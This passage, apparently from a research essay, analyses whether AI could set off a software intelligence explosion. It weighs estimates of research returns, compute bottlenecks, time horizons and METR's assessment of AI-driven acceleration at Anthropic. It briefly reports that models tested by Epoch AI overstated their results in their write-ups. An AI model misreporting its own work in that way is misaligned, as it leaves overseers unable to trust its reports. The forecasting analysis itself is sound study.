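| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Epoch AI's estimates for other kinds of software are 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under constraints), 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing AI learns from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic puzzle.

Forethought expects *r* for AI as a whole to be higher than most of these figures, at roughly 1 to 4, because studies of training efficiency leave out two sources of progress. Companies improve models after the main training and find ways to run them faster, which might double *r*. Better software also gives models new abilities, which might double it again. Both sources exist, but the size of each adjustment is a judgement, and the upper end of the range depends on them. Forethought then lowers its range to 0.5 to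 2 for a fixed stock of chips, because growing computing power probably helped researchers find the past improvements.

An *r* slightly above 1 is a reasonable central guess for AI software, but the evidence does not rule out a value below 1. In the table, only the estimate that counts papers has a range entirely above 1, and that result did not hold under a different measure of effort.

### How fast AI software improves

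Tadepalli calculates that knowing the growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion occurs in the model, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

The usual figure of threefold a year comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models by Ho and colleagues. The study covers *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to pretrain a model to a given standard halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold efficiency gain each year. The 95% range for the annual gain is wide, from about 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold.

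*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026) lists two more figures close to this one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that progress was about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated about threefold from the falling prices of openly available models, after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition. These figures are weaker confirmation than they appear, because Amodei's is a guess and Gundlach's concerns the cost of running models rather than training them.

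Pretraining is also only part of the work, because companies then train models further, for example to follow instructions or to reason at length before answering. Two estimates in Cunningham and colleagues' survey cover the whole process. Whitfill and two co-authors put progress at 3.5-fold a year in 2025, with a 95% range of twofold to 37-fold. Ho put it at tenfold a year in February 2026, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. If effort triples each year, these figures imply *r* values of 1.1 and 2.1.

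The pretraining figure is probably too low for AI software overall, since it leaves out the later stages of training and stops in 2023. The case for tenfold is harder to judge because researchers can't observe efficiency directly. They infer it from performance gains that extra compute doesn't explain, and companies have published little about the compute behind their models since 2024. Suppose a new model matches last year's best, and outsiders estimate that it took a third of the compute. If it actually took two thirds, efficiency rose 1.5-fold instead of threefold. If research effort tripled over the same year, *r* falls from 1 to 0.4.

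Rates of progress based on companies that are catching up may exaggerate how quickly a laboratory at the frontier can find improvements of its own. Ho mentions the Chinese company DeepSeek, which seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 model within months while using less training compute. Unlike the leader, a follower knows the goal is within reach and can train its model on text that the leader's model produced.

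Progress also varies widely between tasks. According to figures Forethought collected, the compute needed to train image-recognition systems to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. For machine translation and the game of Go, it halved every four to six months, though these figures cover shorter periods and rest on rougher data. Across computer algorithms in general, nearly half the families studied had hardly improved in several decades. Even for language models, the rate depends on which gains are counted. The lowest estimate Tadepalli cites is a 2.6-fold improvement over eleven years, which includes only gains that work equally well at any scale of training.

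### Better algorithms or better data

"Algorithmic efficiency" may be a misleading name for what these studies measure. In 2025 Beren Millidge argued that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". Better training text can raise measured efficiency with no change to the training method. Companies have removed duplicates and low-quality pages from the web text they collect. They have also spent heavily on material for the later stages of training, such as practice problems with answers that a computer can check.

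If Millidge is right, past estimates of *r* may be too high. Spending on data would raise measured efficiency, but a count of researchers or papers would leave out much of the effort behind the gain. Hardly any public estimates exist of what laboratories spend on data, so nobody can correct for this.

The argument also affects whether past progress is a good guide to a software intelligence explosion. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips can invent algorithms, but they may not be able to produce new facts about the world or examples of expert work. Cunningham and colleagues think companies can gain from filtering only once. They consider training problems more promising, because AI systems could help design them. AI could also check and sort existing data, which would make improvements in data part of the feedback loop.

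Ho and colleagues (2024) argued that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same amount of data. If so, a shortage of text is less likely to stop that progress. But this doesn't rule out the possibility that earlier gains came from people supplying better training data, so *r* depends on how much of that data AI can produce itself.

### What counts as research effort

Measuring research effort is at least as hard. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light in their 2020 study of research productivity. They gave up because they could not assemble a record of all the relevant research, which included work on electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. AI has the same problem. Language models commonly use residual connections, which pass information past some layers of a network. These were largely inspired by work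 in computer vision, so a count of papers on language processing would leave out the people who invented them.

A laboratory's headcount is a simple alternative, but it includes staff who do no research and counts a new graduate the same as a leading scientist. It also leaves out outsiders whose ideas the laboratory uses. In Tadepalli's calculation, staff at leading laboratories grow about 2.4-fold a year, while research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23%. With the sector-wide rate and the same growth in efficiency, *r* would be about 4.4 instead of 1.07. This is surely too high, since many of those people do work that never reaches the best models, but it shows that outside contributions could make the true value considerably higher than an estimate based on a few companies.

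Leaving out the compute that laboratories use for experiments has the opposite effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to the final training of models it released, with the rest going to experiments and other training runs. Compute for experiments has also grown faster than staff. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that spending on compute was rising fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, although not all of it pays for research.

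To combine people and chips, economists usually weight the growth of each by its share of spending. Ho and Whitfill estimated that compute was about two thirds of research spending and was growing 3.7-fold a year, while staff were the other third and were growing 2.3-fold. With these weights, total effort grows about 3.2-fold a year. Using this rate instead of headcount growth lowers Tadepalli's *r* from 1.07 to 0.8.

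It is better to count compute as part of research effort, because laboratories would be unlikely to spend most of their research budgets on it if it contributed nothing. Estimates based on headcount alone therefore probably overstate what researchers achieve by themselves. Leaving out work done outside the laboratories biases the estimates in the opposite direction, and the data are too poor to show which error is larger.

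### Comparison with other industries

The *r* of about one third for the US economy comes from Bloom and colleagues, who divided growth in productivity (the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital) by growth in the number of researchers. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity rose by 1.4% a year and research effort by about 5%.

Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the figures and got an *r* of about 0.25, but they doubt that either number means much. A model in which research effort has no effect on productivity fits the data almost as well. They conclude that anyone who believes growth in research drove US productivity must do so for other reasons. Sixty-seven years of official statistics are not enough to settle the question, so a few years of estimates about AI companies deserve little confidence.

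Computer hardware is at the other extreme, with an *r* that has historically been about 7, according to estimates cited by Forethought. The estimate for graphics processors between 2006 and 2022 is about 5. Forethought considers both figures somewhat high. AI software appears to fall between hardware and the wider economy. Hardware's *r* has been well above 1 for decades, which makes an *r* above 1 believable for AI software but doesn't show that AI software has reached it.

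### Experiments that could narrow the range

Better statistics would help, and Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish the compute used to train recent models, their spending on experiments and data, and the number of researchers at each level of seniority. Ho and Whitfill think further analysis of the existing data would reveal little more. They also worry about the equation itself, which Jones designed for an economy where the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. Automation might multiply AI's research workforce by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation sets no firm limit on how much work can be done at once, so it predicts almost immediate progress from a large enough workforce, even though experiments take time to run.

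They therefore propose experiments, one of which would measure how much progress comes from data. Suppose a new model needs an eighth of the compute that an older one did, so efficiency has doubled three times. Researchers could train a model with the old method on the new data. If this alone cut the compute to a quarter, better data would account for two of the three doublings. An experiment could change one thing at a time, whereas existing studies compare models that differ in many ways at once.

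Another proposal is to randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and compare how many improvements they find. If those with small budgets found nearly as many, the growth of computing power would explain little of the past progress, and estimates based on people alone would be more trustworthy. If they found far fewer, *r* on a fixed stock of chips would be well below the historical figure. A related test would check whether methods that succeed in small training runs keep their advantage in large ones. If they do, AI researchers could test many ideas in small runs.

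The last test is the hardest because it requires enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have. Ho and Whitfill do not expect experiments to resolve the whole dispute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a similar trial in which laboratories vary both the labour and the compute that each team receives, and note that AI agents could replace some of the people to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. Their answers would be opinions, but these managers choose between researchers and compute whenever they set a budget.

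## Would scarce computing power or tasks only humans can do stop the acceleration?

An *r* above 1 produces acceleration only if extra AI labour keeps producing extra research. A shortage of chips or people could prevent this. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a software intelligence explosion by definition adds none. Some of the research may also need people, whose number does not grow with the software. How much either shortage matters depends on how well AI labour can substitute for chips or people.

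### How easily one input replaces another

A delivery firm with ten vans and ten drivers delivers no more parcels if it hires ten more drivers, because they would have no vans. But a farmer who wants a field weeded can use more workers and less weedkiller, or the reverse, because each can largely replace the other.

Economists measure this difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If wages rise 10% relative to the price of weedkiller and the farmer responds by using 20% more weedkiller per worker, σ is 2. The delivery firm needs one driver per van whatever the wage, so its σ is 0.

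When σ is 1 or more, increasing one input can raise output without limit even if the other input is fixed, but when σ is below 1, output approaches a ceiling set by the fixed input.

### The limit set by human tasks

Suppose AI can do a share α of all research tasks, in unlimited quantities and at no cost, while a fixed number of people do the rest. If σ is below 1, Tadepalli shows that research output can rise at most by this factor:

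(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here σ describes how far more work on one research task makes up for less work on another.

If AI takes over half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half and do twice as much of each. When σ is near 0, output only doubles, because every task is indispensable and the slowest one limits output. When σ is 0.5, output quadruples, because the unlimited work on the automated half partly makes up for the scarce work on the human half.

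| Share of tasks automated | Limit at σ near 0 | Limit at σ = 0.5 | Limit at σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 130,000 times |

When σ is 0 and α is 90%, the formula gives the tenfold limit in Thorstad's example of a partly improvable algorithm. Economists apply the same formula to automation in the wider economy.

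These limits apply to research effort, and progress may speed up by less than effort does. If duplicated effort makes λ 0.5, a hundredfold rise in effort makes progress only ten times faster. But the limit on effort rises steeply as the last human tasks disappear. Human tasks would eventually stop the acceleration if the set of them stayed fixed, but might not if it kept shrinking.

### Chips for experiments

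Even if AI automated every human task, AI researchers would still need compute for experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ between researchers and the compute they use. In their model, if σ is above 1, progress accelerates under the usual condition that *r* exceeds 1. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so an explosion requires β to be below zero, meaning that ideas get easier to find. If ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

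If σ is exactly 1, *r* has to exceed 1 divided by labour's share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill's figure for that share is about a third, so the threshold would be about 3.

If σ is below 1, an explosion can't last, but a large temporary speed-up is still possible. Suppose compute accounts for two thirds of research spending and labour for the rest. In Whitfill and Wu's equation, unlimited free labour would multiply research effort by at most 1.5 if σ is 0.5, but by up to 38 if σ is 0.9.

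### Two opposite estimates

Whitfill and Wu use 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and China's DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. If they chose the cheapest mix of staff and compute, σ can be estimated from how much compute per employee rose as its relative price fell.

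When Whitfill and Wu counted research compute itself, they estimated σ at 2.58, which means labour and compute replace each other easily. When they instead counted the number of experiments near the size of the largest models that this compute could run, they estimated σ at −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative σ, but this estimate is not statistically different from zero. If σ is zero, researchers and large experiments cannot replace each other, and adding more of one would not speed up research without more of the other.

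The results conflict because compute became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. If the price of compute halves and the largest training runs become ten times as big, an experiment at that scale costs five times as much. When companies spend a growing share of their budgets on compute, they look as if they are switching to a cheaper input if we measure the price of compute, but if we measure the price of a large experiment, they are spending more on something that has become more expensive, as firms do when they cannot manage without it.

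Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data and methods:

| Version | σ, counting research compute | σ, counting large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024, when AI may have begun to help | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for possible bias | 2.77 | 0.13 |

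They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but calculating compute prices differently lowers the high estimate to 0.89, below the dividing line. Another reason to doubt the high estimate is that σ changed when the size of training runs was added to the calculation, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right thing to count.

A more serious weakness of the low estimate is that it assumes each company's research compute was always one third of its training compute. Whitfill and Wu had no record of each company's research compute, so they based this ratio on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The assumption implies that every company could run the same number of large experiments every year. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio changed. The one-third ratio is also in doubt. If, as estimated, only 10% of OpenAI's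 research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, the ratio would be nine.

A σ of zero is also hard to reconcile with the history of AI. If the number of large experiments stayed constant between 2014 and 2024, and extra researchers contributed nothing without more such experiments, then research effort did not grow over that decade. But measured algorithmic efficiency kept rising at a fairly steady rate, so ideas would not have been getting harder to find. More probably, researchers learned to do more with small experiments, or some of the measured efficiency gains came from something other than research.

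Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, and that seems right. The study shows that the answer depends most on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, but 27 observations with a guessed value for research compute are not enough to establish whether they do.

### Doing more with the same chips

Researchers could get around a shortage of computing power by running smaller experiments. If they can predict how a method will perform at full size from a test one thousandth as large, they can run a thousand tests with the computing power of one full-size test. However, Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed saving like this doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. It raises the limit set by scarce computing power only once. To keep raising that limit, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large results from small ones.

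Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that researchers already extrapolate from very small training runs, and that more research could improve the methods. They also accept that researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at ever larger scales, and they call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. If the stock of chips were fixed, though, the largest training runs would stop growing, so a test at a given fraction of their size would stop needing more compute.

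AI could also choose experiments better. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems are sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will succeed. Suppose one experiment in ten now leads to an improvement. If better selection raised this to one in five, the same chips would yield twice as many improvements. But even perfect selection could raise the number only tenfold, so any further gain would have to come from larger improvements.

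As software becomes more efficient, a laboratory needs fewer chips to run the same number of AI researchers, so it could also move chips from researchers to experiments. But if half the chips run experiments at the start, this can at most double the compute for experiments.

Forethought thinks the two main obstacles to a software intelligence explosion are the shortage of chips for experiments and the months it takes to train each new model, and that there are plausible ways around both. The ones described here could make AI progress several times faster, and perhaps much faster still if combined. It is less clear whether they could sustain an acceleration, because better selection and moving chips both have limits, and nobody has shown how far prediction from small experiments can improve.

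### Algorithms that help only at large scale

Small experiments are less useful if the best ideas show their value only in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the progress in language models came from such ideas.

They started from the estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where the gain came from, they took a small modern model and replaced one part at a time with an older version. Most of the modern parts saved less than half the compute. They then compared the complete modern design with an LSTM, the type of network commonly used for language before 2017. The modern design needed about an eighth of the compute. Adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested brought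 the total gain to 76-fold, a small fraction of 22,000.

The gap narrowed when they varied the size of the models. Most current language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of small sizes and found that transformers benefited more from every increase in compute. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest standard of text prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one.

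Extending these trends to the training budgets of 2023 gave the transformer a 352-fold advantage. Better balancing model size and the amount of training text gave a further 3.7-fold gain, which also matters more in large runs. The other improvements gave only a 2.6-fold gain. Multiplying the three gives a gain in efficiency of about 3,360-fold, or nearly twelve doublings, of which more than ten depend on scale.

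The total is very uncertain because the extrapolation covers budgets many thousands of times larger than those in the experiments. A 25% change in the difference between the two trends would put the total anywhere from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. Better tuning might also have improved the LSTMs, which few researchers have tried to scale up. But the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the progress in the sensitivity tests.

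Scale also affects how easily researchers can discover a good idea. A single test in a small model would have shown that the transformer was useful, but not that it would eventually save hundreds of times as much compute as it used. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some algorithms might perform worse in small models and better in large ones, so researchers with limited compute could discard them.

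But their own experiments are also encouraging for anyone short of chips. The final runs took three days on eight graphics processors. They were enough to show that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, though not to reliably estimate its size in a large model. AI researchers could use similar series of small runs to select promising methods, then save the largest experiments for the few methods that need them.

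### What happens if chips stop growing

Part of the measured progress in algorithms may have come from growth in compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's advantage over an LSTM grew from about 77-fold at 2017 training budgets to 352-fold at 2023 budgets, an increase that required no new algorithms.

Whether efficiency appears to improve can depend on the model used for comparison. A design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of a network for each token, roughly halves the compute a transformer needs. Suppose companies train such models on ever larger budgets without changing the design. Their efficiency would seem to improve by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but would stay at about twice that of an ordinary transformer.

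If training runs stopped growing, gains of this kind would stop too, and historical estimates that include them would overstate *r* in a software intelligence explosion. According to Gundlach and colleagues, efficiency rose about 2.1-fold a year at the frontier. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same research for a figure of 1.5-fold at small scale. If research effort tripled each year, *r* would be 0.7 at the frontier and 0.4 at small scale.

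Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case, in which better algorithms raise an AI's capabilities only until training compute becomes the limit. After that, no new algorithm helps until the company gets more chips. With a fixed stock of chips, AI researchers would speed up progress for a while, and then progress would stall.

They reply that laboratories may have developed algorithms suited to large training runs because they expected their runs to grow. With a fixed stock of chips, laboratories would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic researchers already do. The past bias towards large scale would then reflect what companies wanted, and AI researchers might overcome it.

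No experiment has tested that reply, but the evidence on scale leaves room for progress to continue on a fixed stock of chips, because that stock would still be very large. If someone had invented the transformer in 2023, its full 352-fold advantage would have been available at once, without further growth in compute. Such discoveries are rare, however. The move from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the progress, measured in doublings, that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. Steady acceleration on fixed chips would require AI to make major discoveries regularly, and a record dominated by one such discovery is weak evidence that it could.

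### Two conditions for acceleration

Tadepalli's model addresses the shortage of human labour. In the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

To avoid this, Tadepalli divides research into tasks and distinguishes two kinds of AI progress. *Capability* is the share of tasks that AI can do, which is α in the limit formula. *Efficiency* is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute. Tadepalli holds fixed the number of human researchers and the compute that runs the AI researchers.

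The acceleration cannot continue unless AI improves in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI labour becomes abundant on some tasks, but research approaches a limit set by how fast people can do the rest. If only capability improves, the laboratory spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks, so it can never do more research than its people and that fixed supply of AI labour could do together.

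Acceleration therefore requires efficiency returns and capability returns to both exceed 1. Efficiency returns are the usual *r* applied to the compute needed to run AI. Capability returns measure how many times the limit set by human tasks doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the long run, the lower of the two determines whether progress speeds up.

Progress can accelerate indefinitely in this model even though AI never automates all research, because the human share keeps shrinking. At Tadepalli's central σ of 0.61, reducing the human share from 10% to 5% raises the limit about sixfold. Chan and colleagues cite a similar result from a model of both software and hardware, in which fast enough automation can overcome the bottleneck. They add that nobody has good data on which research tasks will remain hard to automate.

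### Using time horizons to measure automation

There is no complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates the automated share from *time horizons*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

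Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. A horizon of eight hours would therefore automate all the work people do on tasks shorter than eight hours. To estimate how working hours divide between short and long tasks, Tadepalli fits a curve to the lengths of METR's tasks. On this curve, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. If people were still doing 10% of the research, they would do 4% after one doubling and 1.6% after two.

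METR found that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to better software and the rest to larger training runs, which would be impossible with a fixed stock of chips. Software progress alone would double horizons about every 286 days, and the human share of research would fall by roughly 69% a year. The limit on research would then rise nearly twentyfold, or 4.3 doublings, each year. Staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year, or 1.24 doublings. Dividing 4.3 by 1.24 gives capability returns of about 3.45.

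This looks well above 1, but the evidence is thin. Tadepalli fitted the curve to only 15 tasks longer than four hours, and the longest took people 18.5 hours, while some AI research projects last for months. METR's tasks also have a clear scope and are scored automatically, unlike choosing what to investigate. If AI improved at the measured tasks but not at choosing research directions, time horizons would overstate how much research it could take over.

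The value of σ is uncertain too. Nobody has estimated it for AI research tasks, so Tadepalli borrows 0.61 from a model of how AI automation would affect the economy. If σ were 0, capability returns would fall to 1.35. Keeping σ at 0.61 but fitting the curve to all tasks longer than one hour would reduce them to 1.37. With both changes, they would fall to 0.53, and tasks only humans can do would prevent a sustained acceleration.

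### Why half the simulations do not mean a 50% chance

Efficiency returns are the tighter constraint. Their central value is 1.07, so a fall of just over 6% would take them below 1. In Tadepalli's simulation, they were the lower of the two in 80% of the draws.

| Result | Share of simulated draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions met | 49% |
| Only the capability condition met | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition met | 7% |
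| Neither condition met | 7% |

The 49%, like the 56% of draws in which efficiency returns exceed 1, depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose, so it is not a probability. The data also describe past AI development, and some of them cover different periods. For example, the main estimate of efficiency growth covers April 2024 to November 2025, while the estimate of laboratory staff growth relies largely on data since late 2022.

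The model also leaves out factors that could change the result in either direction. It includes the chips that run AI researchers but not the chips that test their ideas, so a shortage of compute for experiments could prevent an explosion even when both conditions hold. It treats AI that surpasses the best human researchers at a task only as a gain in efficiency, so it doesn't cover an explosion driven by superhuman judgement about what to research. It also doesn't describe what would happen if AI took over every task. The simulation is more useful for showing which uncertainties matter than for estimating the odds of an explosion.

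How fast efficiency improves matters far more than any other input to the model. Both conditions held in 85% of the draws in the fastest fifth for efficiency growth and in none of those in the slowest fifth. Learning exactly how fast time horizons grow would remove almost none of the model's uncertainty, because capability returns are usually high enough already.

The most valuable measurement would therefore be how fast the compute needed to run a frontier model at a fixed level of performance is falling. A leading laboratory could measure this without inferring it from prices, by giving successive models the same research tasks and recording how much compute each needs to match an earlier model's results. To find out whether experiments are the tighter constraint, it would also have to record how much compute it uses to test each improvement, and whether that amount rises as its models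 grow.

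## Has AI begun to speed up AI research?

Estimates of the returns to research come from years when people did almost all the work. In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude Code, a coding agent (an agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, for example by writing code, running it and fixing the errors). Since then, AI has taken over a growing part of the research at leading companies, so researchers can start to look for the feedback loop directly. The best evidence suggests that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, probably mainly because of AI. But this evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and most of it is secret.

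### What agents can do in a laboratory

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents, working without human help, completed 46% of the tasks its researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

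When AI agents succeed twice as often, they can save researchers far more than twice as much time. Suppose researchers give agents 100 tasks that would take a researcher three hours each, spend half an hour checking every result, and redo the failures themselves. At a 23% success rate, the researchers spend 281 hours instead of 300. At 46%, they spend 212 hours and work 1.4 times as fast. At 79%, they would spend 113 hours and work 2.7 times as fast.

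But researchers choose what to hand over, so the 46% does not describe the work they keep. Agents also need more help with longer tasks. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI found that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

METR tested publicly available models on its own tasks and found that their time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The best models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The doubling time was 4.3 months in the data Tadepalli used, so the pace seems to have risen by about a fifth, though the change of tasks may explain some of the difference.

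The same update covered tasks that a computer cannot grade. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Epoch AI tested invention more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It let models run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about invention. A single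 method is a small sample, but the models' difficulty with it fits METR's finding that they are weakest where nobody can specify in advance what a good answer looks like.

### Why it is easy to overstate the speed-up

The simplest way to measure AI's effect is to ask the people who use it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a May 2026 METR survey in which technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's researchers reported a roughly fourfold productivity gain, according to the document that accompanied Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company released to selected organisations in April.

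People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. Models have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust self-reports. METR (2026) considered an earlier Anthropic staff survey weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

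Another problem is that people do more of a task when it becomes easier. Suppose a researcher uses AI to make ten charts in an hour, each of which would take an hour by hand. If the researcher would otherwise have made only the two most useful charts, AI has turned two hours of work into one, which is a twofold gain rather than the tenfold gain suggested by counting charts.

Counts of computer code have a similar weakness. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported in Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) that each engineer added about eight times as many lines of code a day to the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR examined what this implies for research. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time coding, and every piece of useful code needs a fixed amount of other work, such as deciding what to build. Instant coding would then only double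 their output of useful code. An eightfold rise therefore means that AI is also speeding up the other work, that engineers can skip some of it, or that much of the extra code is worth less.

The number of experiments is a more direct measure of research progress. OpenAI's experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, and researchers who used its coding agent more tended to run more experiments. But eWeek notes that the supply of compute also grew substantially, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the agent.

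Benchmarks exaggerate AI's contribution to research when they test only the parts it does well. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, such as making a program run faster, but solve few complex debugging problems, and a laboratory needs both kinds of work. Favaro and Clark also compared Claude with human researchers at choosing the next step in a project. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This is evidence that Claude's research judgement is improving, although choosing the next step is easier than choosing a whole direction.

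### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) avoids many of these problems because it starts from how fast the models improve. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

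The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's scale for combining many benchmarks into one score per model. Since October 2025, scores at Anthropic have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

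The estimate depends on how METR analyses the scores. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, AI's help alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate.

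Outsiders cannot check that attribution because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR could state its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on redacted material, but it adds that much of this material can plausibly be interpreted in more than one way. The public evidence therefore supports the doubling better than it supports the 80%.

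Anthropic's estimate was only slightly lower. Its public risk report in August described a considerable speed-up from AI, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. These estimates are close to a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, set at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July.

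### What the ECI trend shows

Epoch AI, whose public scores cover a longer period, finds that the highest score rose by a steady 14 points a year after September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. The best models without such reasoning had gained 6 points a year.

A straight line on this scale represents exponential growth. Tenfold more training compute adds about 15 points, so 14 points a year is equivalent to multiplying training compute more than eightfold every year. An acceleration would make the line bend upwards.

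The newest scores have risen faster than before. Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026, and at the earlier rate the record would have reached about 168 by early November. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, according to Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. The record therefore rose by more than 11 points in five months, roughly twice the earlier rate. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched the new record a week later. But the estimate of a faster rate depends on only a few models, and the margin of error on a typical recent score is about three points either way.

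Public scores can also hide an acceleration, because companies use their best models internally before releasing them. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no change in the underlying rate. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

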